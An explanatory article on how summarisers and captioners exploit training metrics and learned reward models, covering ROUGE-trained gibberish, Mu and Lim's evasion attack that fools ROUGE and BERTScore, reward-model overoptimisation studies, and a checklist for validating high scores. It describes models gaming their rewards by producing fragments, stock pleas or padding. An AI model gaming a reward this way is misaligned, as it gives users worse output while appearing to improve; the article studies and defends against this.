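A summariser trained only to raise ROUGE fails in much the same way as a captioner trained on CIDEr. Later researchers replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between summaries, and readers clearly preferred the resulting summaries. But when training raised the reward too far, the summaries got worse again and eventually became gibberish.

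### The highest ROUGE and the worst text

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training a summariser on CNN/DailyMail:

- Human summaries: the model learns to predict each next word of the reference.
- ROUGE-L: the model starts from that ordinary training and then goes through self-critical training, as captioners do, with ROUGE-L as the score.
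- Both: each update combines the two objectives.

Crowd workers then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five workers per summary.

| Trained on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

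Of the three models, the one trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, beating the mixed model by 1.3 points on ROUGE-1, but its summaries were by far the least readable.

One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained summary begins with two good sentences but soon becomes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with 44 for the mixed model and 42 for the model trained on human summaries. The fragments are useless to a reader, but "Lewis Hamilton has" matches three consecutive words of the reference, and an "And" near the end matches one more.

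Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed objective is a weighted sum of the two losses:

loss = γ × ROUGE loss + (1 − γ) × word-prediction loss, with γ = 0.9984

γ is this close to 1 because the two losses differ greatly in size, so it doesn't mean that the human summaries hardly mattered. Predicting human text makes it costly for the model to write "In. . . And." The mixed model kept just over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the best ratings for both readability and relevance.

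However, the mixed objective did not prevent factual errors. The mixed model's summary of the same article says that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the article says that Nico Rosberg had beaten his team-mate, Hamilton, only once in 11 races. Paulus and colleagues did not ask the raters about accuracy, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the mixed objective made the summaries more or less accurate.

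### Unreadable text that beats real summarisers

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that writes bad text on purpose. It has two steps:

1. A neural network reads the article and predicts which of its words the reference contains. This works because about three quarters of the words in the references also occur in the articles.
2. A simple rule looks for the longest runs of consecutive predicted words in the article and strings them together.

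For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the resulting summary ends with "three in the. the Ashes and he s." It scored 56.8 on ROUGE-1, while a fluent summary by SimCLS, a leading summariser at the time, scored 55.5. The next table gives averages over the full CNN/DailyMail test set.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
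| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Broken text, runs of three or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
| Broken text, runs of two or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

Allowing shorter runs raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but lowered ROUGE-2, probably because shorter runs preserve fewer pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-2 was therefore harder to inflate, though the broken text still scored higher on it than Bottom-Up did.

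BERTScore was even easier to exploit. With the default settings, a summary consisting of a single full stop averaged about 0.892, higher than any summariser in the comparison. Mu and Lim also found a long string of symbols with a high BERTScore and put it before the broken text. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so it processed only the symbols, while ROUGE ignored them. The combined text beat Bottom-Up on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, so high scores on several metrics don't guarantee readable text either.

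This result disproves a common defence of ROUGE, that its mistakes on single texts cancel out over a whole test set, because the mistakes favoured the same bad system on article after article. It is not evidence that ordinary summarisers get their scores this way, and anyone who looked at the output would see that it wasn't a summary. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) ran a milder test that dropped, replaced or reordered words in summaries. BERTScore and BARTScore, which are both based on language models, reached an accuracy of only 60%.

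### Learning a reward from human choices

A reward model takes a document and a summary and returns a number. To train it, people read a document and choose the better of two summaries, A and B. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to it:

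loss = −log P(chosen summary preferred to the other)

In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of choices. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The summariser then learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

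R = r(x, y) − β × log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

x is the document and y is the summary. p is the probability of the summary under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The average of log(p/p₀) over the summaries that the model being trained writes is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two models, in nats. If training has made a summary 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35.

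The penalty keeps the model from always writing one kind of summary. It also keeps the output similar to the summaries the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable.

The strength of the penalty depends on β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each summary's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra point of reward multiplies a summary's probability relative to others by about 17 when β = 0.35, and by about 485 million when β = 0.05. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a small β still leaves a lot of room for exploiting errors in the reward.

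### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise CNN/DailyMail news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human choices for each collection. Each choice was among four summaries. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts, though nothing in its design favoured copying.

People preferred the copying model's summaries to the human references for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts. For 80% of the news articles, they also preferred them to summaries from a model trained on the references, although that model had a higher ROUGE-1 score (39.5 against 37.4). In both collections, however, people preferred the first three sentences of the text to the copying model's summaries.

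Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and collection, and counted those in which the source supported every statement:

| Trained on | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 29 | 26 |
| Human summaries | 19 | 8 |
| Human summaries, then human choices | 20 | 11 |

The model that learned from human summaries before human choices copied far less, but it often paraphrased badly, for example by swapping names.

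Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers suspect some labellers just checked whether a summary was copied, because this is a quick way to confirm it is accurate. The labellers and the researchers made the same choice only 46% of the time on Reddit posts, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, so a model that predicted their choices more accurately would have had the same problem.

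ROUGE doesn't discourage copying either, but a summariser can score high without copying. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) added a reward for new phrasing, and its summaries became much more abstractive while their ROUGE scores stayed close to or above the best scores at the time.

### Better labels and better summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took more care in collecting human choices. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguous wording. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

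The texts were Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and the references were the posters' own summaries. The researchers kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length. They released 64,832 human comparisons.

The main test was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the reference. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the reward, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large, trained only on human summaries, won 43% of the time. A reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote summaries longer than the references, but even after a statistical correction for length it won about 65% of the time. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top overall score of 7, compared with 23% of the references.

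This model copied slightly less than the same-sized model trained on human summaries. It took 46% of its word pairs from the post in the original order, compared with 49% for the other model. It also wrote good summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles without any training on news. These averaged 5.25 out of 7, against 5.54 for references almost twice as long.

On the Reddit posts, the reward-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained on human summaries, so a developer relying on ROUGE would have rejected the better models.

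The experiment doesn't show that collecting comparisons is the best use of labellers' time. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford as many hours of writing good summaries to train the other models on.

### How often the reward model agreed with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each score picked the summary that a labeller preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, which makes the task harder than comparing different systems.

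| Summaries written by | Reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model, human summaries | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B model, human summaries | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B model, reward-trained | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B model, news | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.9% |

The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with each other. ROUGE agreed with them only slightly more often than chance on summaries from ordinary models, and no more often than chance on summaries from the reward-trained model. On news, picking the longer summary matched labellers' choices more often than ROUGE did, and almost as often as the reward model did.

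To test what the reward model had learned, the researchers also reversed the roles of the people in summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97% of the time, although such a swap hardly affects ROUGE-1.

The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them, and other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time when it was shorter and 89% of the time when it was longer. For the reward model, these figures were 66% and 89%.

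The reward model scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58% of the time. A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually gave a summary a higher score if it ended with "What should I do?", even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where that question is common, so the model had probably learned to associate it with good summaries.

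### From better summaries to gibberish

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model, to find out how far they could raise the reward before quality fell. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with the references.

At first the summaries improved. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

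Small changes in β could have a large effect on the model. The KL divergence from the starting model was 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. The paper prints samples from a model at 250 nats. A typical summary from that model is about 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as it was before training, so the starting model would practically never have written it.

One of these samples summarises a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics. It starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends by demanding a change of "policy", with a "pls". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also contain "stubbornly" and "negatively effecting", and both mention a "tried reasonable compromise offer". The repetition suggests that these were stock phrases that earned a high reward rather than facts from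 the posts. Many of the samples end with "pls halp", which fits the smaller reward model's bias towards requests for advice.

Training on ROUGE produced sentence fragments and training on a reward model produced long, urgent pleas, but a reader can still tell from either kind of summary roughly what each post was about.

### Choosing the best of n

In best-of-n selection, a developer has a summariser write n summaries of a document and keeps the one with the highest score, instead of training the summariser on that score. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare ROUGE with three reward models, taking up to 2,048 summaries per post from a model trained on human summaries.

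Selecting summaries by ROUGE did not consistently improve them. Human preference peaked with fewer candidates to choose from than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE did badly even though it compares each candidate with the reference, which a summariser doesn't have in normal use. The test favours the reward models somewhat, because they learned from the same group of labellers who judged the results.

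The KL divergence caused by best-of-n selection has an exact formula. Suppose a summary scores higher than a fraction u of all the summaries that the model writes. It wins if the n − 1 others all score lower, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

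For n = 64, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n = 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It grows slowly, from 1.2 nats for n = 8 to 5.2 for n = 512.

Best-of-64 selection can't make any summary more than 64 times as probable as before, so it is very unlikely to produce text like the gymnastics summary unless the model already writes such text fairly often. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. But Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

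### The shape of the rise and fall

Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human choices, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The tasks were general written instructions, not only summaries.

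With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the highest point of each curve:

| Method | d at the peak | Highest R | R is zero again at |
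|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / 2β | α² / 4β | 4 times the peak KL |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak KL |

For a best-of-n example with invented values, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. The curve peaks at R = 1.25, where d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples. R is already 1.15 with 64 samples, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen. With 60,000 samples, R falls back to 1.16.

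Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but the proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the language model larger barely changed the KL divergence at which quality peaked.

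When quality falls, the reward model must be systematically wrong about unusual texts, because random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then a real increase in quality, so quality still rises. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where people stop preferring them.

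The KL penalty did not solve this problem in their experiments. For a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on training settings.

Collecting new human choices during training is more promising because the reward model can learn from the summariser's latest output. If training covers the same distance d in k equal steps and uses a new reward model for each step, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

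Because a reward model replaced people, the curves also don't measure any gap between what labellers choose and what users need. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser, which copied text from its source, had that problem.

Some methods train the summariser directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4 as the judge, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of human choices. A developer therefore can't calculate in advance how many choices are enough.

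### Searching for texts that a metric scores highly

A reward model is a reference-free metric because it needs only the document and the summary. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that every such metric amounts to a summariser. Anyone with the metric can search for the text that scores highest for a given document. This is impossible with ROUGE in normal use because the search would need the reference.

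They tested this on QuestEval, which generates questions from the document and the summary and checks how many can be answered from the other text. Their search builds a summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raises the score most. These summaries scored higher on QuestEval than those of every system in SummEval and REALSumm, but their ROUGE-2 scores on REALSumm were among the lowest. The researchers did not have people rate the summaries, so the evidence that they were poor comes from other metrics.

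QuestEval also scored nearly all systems in the two collections above the human references. Deutsch and colleagues interpret this as a bias against human writing. QuestEval's weighting of questions came from the same CNN/DailyMail data the systems were trained on, which supports their view. But SummEval's experts also rated many of the systems above the references, so some of these scores may be correct.

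Their translation examples are clearer. A German sentence says a man isn't ill but only has a bad hangover, and the German word for hangover also means tomcat. The text that scored highest on one metric says he has "only one powerful cat", and it scored well above the correct human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems, not to measure progress. That seems right for evaluation, because a system can be tuned to the metric used to judge it. Such metrics can still be useful in training, since training on one improved Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. But the evidence for that improvement came from human judgements, and a higher reward alone would not have shown it.

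### Length, style and unsupported claims in recent work

Writing longer text remains one of the easiest ways to raise a reward. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search snippets, the short texts under each search result, with a reward based on a language model's overview of the results. Without a limit on length, the model raised its reward by writing longer snippets. The best run added a length reward with a weight of 0.2. Training on the unweighted sum of the two rewards made no progress, so the weight needs tuning.

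*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports a better result on style. The researchers were concerned that their summariser would overuse words that trigger the reward, but two of them read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words. They think a length penalty helped by teaching the model to stop in time. The readers had built the system themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison by outsiders.

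Correcting for length doesn't remove a reward's other flaws. In the 2024 study of direct training on preferences, a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey about reasoning rather than summaries, reports that combining several reward models makes them harder to exploit but doesn't fully prevent exploitation.

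These results concern length and wording, not factual accuracy. A developer could add a reward for accuracy, but models can exploit that too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding certain prefixes to summaries raised their scores on some metrics meant to detect unsupported claims. A summariser trained on such a metric could learn to add the prefix without correcting any false statements.

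## How to check a high score before relying on it

A system's score can rise because its text is better, but also because the text is longer, a setting changed, or training exploited a weakness in the metric. The checks below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that a developer pays human judges to rate only systems that have passed the earlier checks.

### Write down the decision first

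Before looking at any scores, it helps to write down what decision they will inform and the smallest improvement that would change it. Separate evidence is needed that the metric works for ranking systems, for filtering single outputs and for training.

The next step is to look for a study that used the metric for the same purpose on similar text. If there is none, someone can choose the better output in 50 pairs from your own systems. The metric must match at least 33 of those choices for its agreement to be significantly better than guessing.

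### Rescore the old system

Evaluation settings can change a score more than a better model does. In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) report that the same system had a BLEU-4 score of 27.9 with five references per image and 54.2 with 40.

Researchers can check a high score against an older system's by running the older system's saved outputs through the code that scores the new ones. If this doesn't reproduce the older system's published score, they should ignore the published score and compare only the two scores they computed. They should report the software and version, the number of references and how the code combines them. ROUGE scores also need the settings for stemming and stop words, CIDEr scores need the rarity weights and the handling of the end marker, and scores from a model judge need the exact model and prompt.

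### Try to match the score without a real system

A high score is poor evidence of skill if a trivial method scores nearly as high. For news summaries, the usual trivial method copies the article's first three sentences.

One way to check a captioning system's high score is to compare it with the score of a baseline that copies captions from the training set. Devlin and colleagues' method finds the training images most similar to the new image, usually 50 to 200 of them, and pools their captions. It then returns the caption most similar to the others. On COCO, this method scored 0.886 on CIDEr, above six of the seven captioning systems in the comparison and above human captions (0.854). But people judged only 26.5% of the copied captions to be at least as good as a human one, compared with 34.0% for a system that generated its own captions and had almost the same BLEU score.

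A weak baseline can make a system look better than it is. In *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), a random caption from the most similar image scored only 11.2 BLEU, while the best version of Devlin and colleagues' method scored 26.0.

Human captions are a misleading baseline too. In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) scored one human caption against the others for the same image or video, and leading models beat it on three of four datasets. On COCO, a random human caption had a BLEU-4 score of 0.152, while captions borrowed by matching object labels reached 0.704. The 0.704 seems to come from picking the borrowed caption that best matched the references, so a real captioning model couldn't be expected to reach it, but it still shows how well a stock caption can score.

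Two more tests need no new system. The first shuffles the captions so that each image gets a caption written for another. If much of the score remains, it comes from generic wording. The second sorts the test images into ten groups by their similarity to the training images, as Devlin and colleagues did. They found that reusing training captions beat a generating system on the most similar images but lost on the least similar, so a gain that appears only on images similar to the training set may come from memorised phrases.

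### Control for length

Sun and colleagues compared 16 summarisers whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. A system that picked sentences at random gained five ROUGE-1 points over that range just by producing longer summaries. The normalised scores below are each system's F-score divided by the F-score of a random system with the same average summary length.

| System | Words | ROUGE-1 | Random system | Normalised |
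|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| Extracted sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| The same, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| Bottom-Up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |

Compression seemed to lower scores by 4.7 points, but after normalisation the compressed summaries score higher than the uncompressed ones. Pointer-Generator, a neural summariser, also overtakes the first three sentences.

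The normalised score helps show whether length explains a gain, but it isn't a better measure of quality. It puts Bottom-Up even further ahead of the first three sentences, although the SummEval experts rated those sentences higher on all four qualities. It also somewhat favours short summaries because, as Sun and colleagues note, they can more easily beat a random summary by a large ratio.

Switching to a metric based on embeddings doesn't remove the effect of length. Sun and colleagues tried five kinds of embedding, and similarity to the reference rose with length up to about 100 words for all of them. People's ratings of informativeness also rise with length. When the summary was just the start of the article, increasing the limit from 50 to 110 words raised the average rating from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7.

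The most direct test is to make both systems write at the same average length and see whether the higher-scoring system keeps its lead. If that isn't possible, the alternative is to report length as a separate result, as *Revisiting the Gold Standard* recommends, and to ask raters about unnecessary content as well as informativeness.

### Use a metric of a different kind

A metric used to train a system or select its outputs is not an independent check on that system, and neither are closely related metrics. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues tested this in machine translation in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). Their system generated 20 translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored best on COMET, a learned metric. For English–Chinese, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 and several other neural metrics also improved, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

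That alone could mean BLEU was wrong, but the selected translations also had higher COMET scores than their human ratings would predict, so selection had inflated COMET. Selecting with BLEURT, a related metric, also inflated COMET, though less. Model judges had the same problem. Selecting with one called Prometheus 2 raised the average score it gave from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score.

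*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sensibly reserves one metric for selecting translations, evaluates them with five others, including BLEU, and has people rate the translations for one language pair.

A captioner trained on CIDEr should be checked with a metric that uses the image, because BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE share too many of CIDEr's errors. One trained on CLIPScore should be checked with a metric that isn't based on CLIP. If the two kinds of metric disagree, the gain may still be real, so people should judge the captions. In Cho and colleagues' study, people preferred captions whose CIDEr score had dropped by 54 points.

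### Scan for known symptoms

A short script can count most of the faults that metric training has produced.

| Symptom | What to count |
|---|---|
| Repetition | outputs that contain the same run of three words twice |
| Unfinished endings | outputs that end in an article, preposition or conjunction |
| Copying | length of word runs shared with the source; whole sentences copied |
| Shrinking vocabulary | different words across all outputs; share of captions that are distinct |
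| Invented content | names and numbers missing from the article; objects missing from the image |

A count is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to run the script on the old system, the new system and the human references, using the same inputs. Devlin and colleagues mention a 2015 captioning system that copied up to 80% of its captions exactly from the training data and still scored near the top.

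*Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) adds a test for generic captions by giving each caption to an image-search model and counting how often the right image is among the first k results. This test depends on the image, unlike counts of the vocabulary used in captions. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning, points out that vocabulary counts ignore both grammar and the image, so random words would do well on them.

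When a captioner has been trained on a metric, the most important check is how many objects it invents. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) found, as Rohrbach and colleagues had, that self-critical training raised the usual scores but made captioners invent more objects. The standard measure is CHAIR, often computed on 500 COCO images, as in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025). With so few images, a rise from 8% to 10% in the share of captions with invented objects could easily be chance. Because CHAIR favours short captions, *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) also reports how many of the real objects the captions mention.

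A script finds only the faults it was written to detect, so someone should also read 50 random outputs. If a new fault affects 5% of outputs, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 has it.

### Ask enough people

The simplest human test shows people two outputs for the same input, in random order, and asks which is better. If people really prefer the new system 55% of the time, the observed share in a sample of n choices varies around 55% with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, known as 80% power, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting 0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n gives n ≈ 785 choices.

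Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the general formula, where δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

| True preference | Choices for 80% power | Choices for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Most studies are much smaller than the first row requires. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* reviewed 284 papers that had people judge long generated texts. The median sample was 170, and none of the papers had calculated the sample size it needed. With 170 choices, a study would detect a 55% preference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the preference, because an observed preference below about 57.5% would not be significant.

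Ratings on a scale need a different calculation, because some raters are stricter and some inputs are harder. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes a difference between the systems, generates artificial ratings with realistic variation, runs the planned test, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. Card, Henderson and colleagues applied this method to the most common design at one 2019 conference, which used three raters and 100 items. With variation typical of most of their datasets, that design was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5).

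The 785 choices also have to be independent and decisive:

- If 35% of comparisons end in a tie, as in Guo and colleagues' study of captions, it takes about 1,200 comparisons to get 785 choices.
- Three people judging the same pair provide less information than three people judging different pairs. If their choices correlate at 0.3, the study needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many judgements. When inputs are plentiful, it is better to judge more of them once, with the work spread over many raters.
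- The inputs should be a random sample. *Better than Random* (2024) found that up to 39.3% of papers with human ratings of a subset didn't explain how they chose it.

Lee suggests estimating the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices. That estimate can be badly wrong, since a pilot in which 56% of 50 people prefer the new system is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 42% to 70%. Using the smallest preference that would change the decision is safer. Lee is right that if a study was too small to detect that preference, a non-significant result isn't evidence that the systems are equal.

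An automatic metric can reduce the number of ratings needed without replacing them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, have people rate both systems' outputs on some inputs and run the metric on all of them. With D for the average difference between the systems:

estimate = D(human, rated inputs) + λ × (D(metric, other inputs) − D(metric, rated inputs))

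Suppose the new system leads by 0.10 rating points and 6 metric points on the rated inputs, and by 8 metric points on the rest. With λ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.01 × (8 − 6) = 0.12. If the metric is biased towards one system, the bias affects both sets of inputs and cancels on average. The method reduces the number of ratings needed by a share of roughly r², where r is the correlation between human and metric score differences. That share is 25% at r = 0.5 and 9% at r = 0.3. Gao and colleagues tested the method only on translation.

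### A captioner that gains eight points

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, a captioner scores 112 on CIDEr after ordinary training and 120 after self-critical training on CIDEr. Its developers want to use it to describe photographs to blind people, so the captions must be true and cover what matters. They decide beforehand to switch to the self-critical version if people prefer its captions in at least 55% of comparisons and it doesn't invent more objects. They rescore both versions with the same code on 5,000 images and again find an eight-point difference.

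| Check | Would confirm the gain | Would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr of the new model after deleting unfinished endings | 119.8 | 114 |
| CIDEr gain on the least familiar tenth of images | 7 points | 1 point |
| Average length in words | 9.5 to 9.6 | 9.5 to 10.4 |
| CLIPScore | 0.758 to 0.775 | 0.758 to 0.757 |
| Captions with unfinished endings | 0.4% to 0.5% | 0.4% to 45% |
| Captions with an invented object | 8.4% to 8.1% | 8.4% to 12.9% |
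| People who prefer the new caption | 460 of 785 | 385 of 785 |

With 460 of 785 choices, the preference is 58.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55.2% to 62.0%. With 385, the preference is 49.0% and the upper limit of the interval is 52.5%, which rules out the 55% the developers hoped for. A result of 410 would be inconclusive, because its interval runs from 48.7% to 55.7% and so includes both 50% and 55%.

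Results may fall in both columns. If unfinished endings are the only fault, the developers can count the end marker during training, retrain and repeat the checks. If CLIPScore stays flat but people clearly prefer the new captions, the developers should go by the human preference. The hardest case is when people prefer the new captions but invented objects have increased. The developers should keep the old model in that case, because a rater who sees the photograph can overlook a bench that isn't there, and a blind reader can't tell that the caption is wrong.
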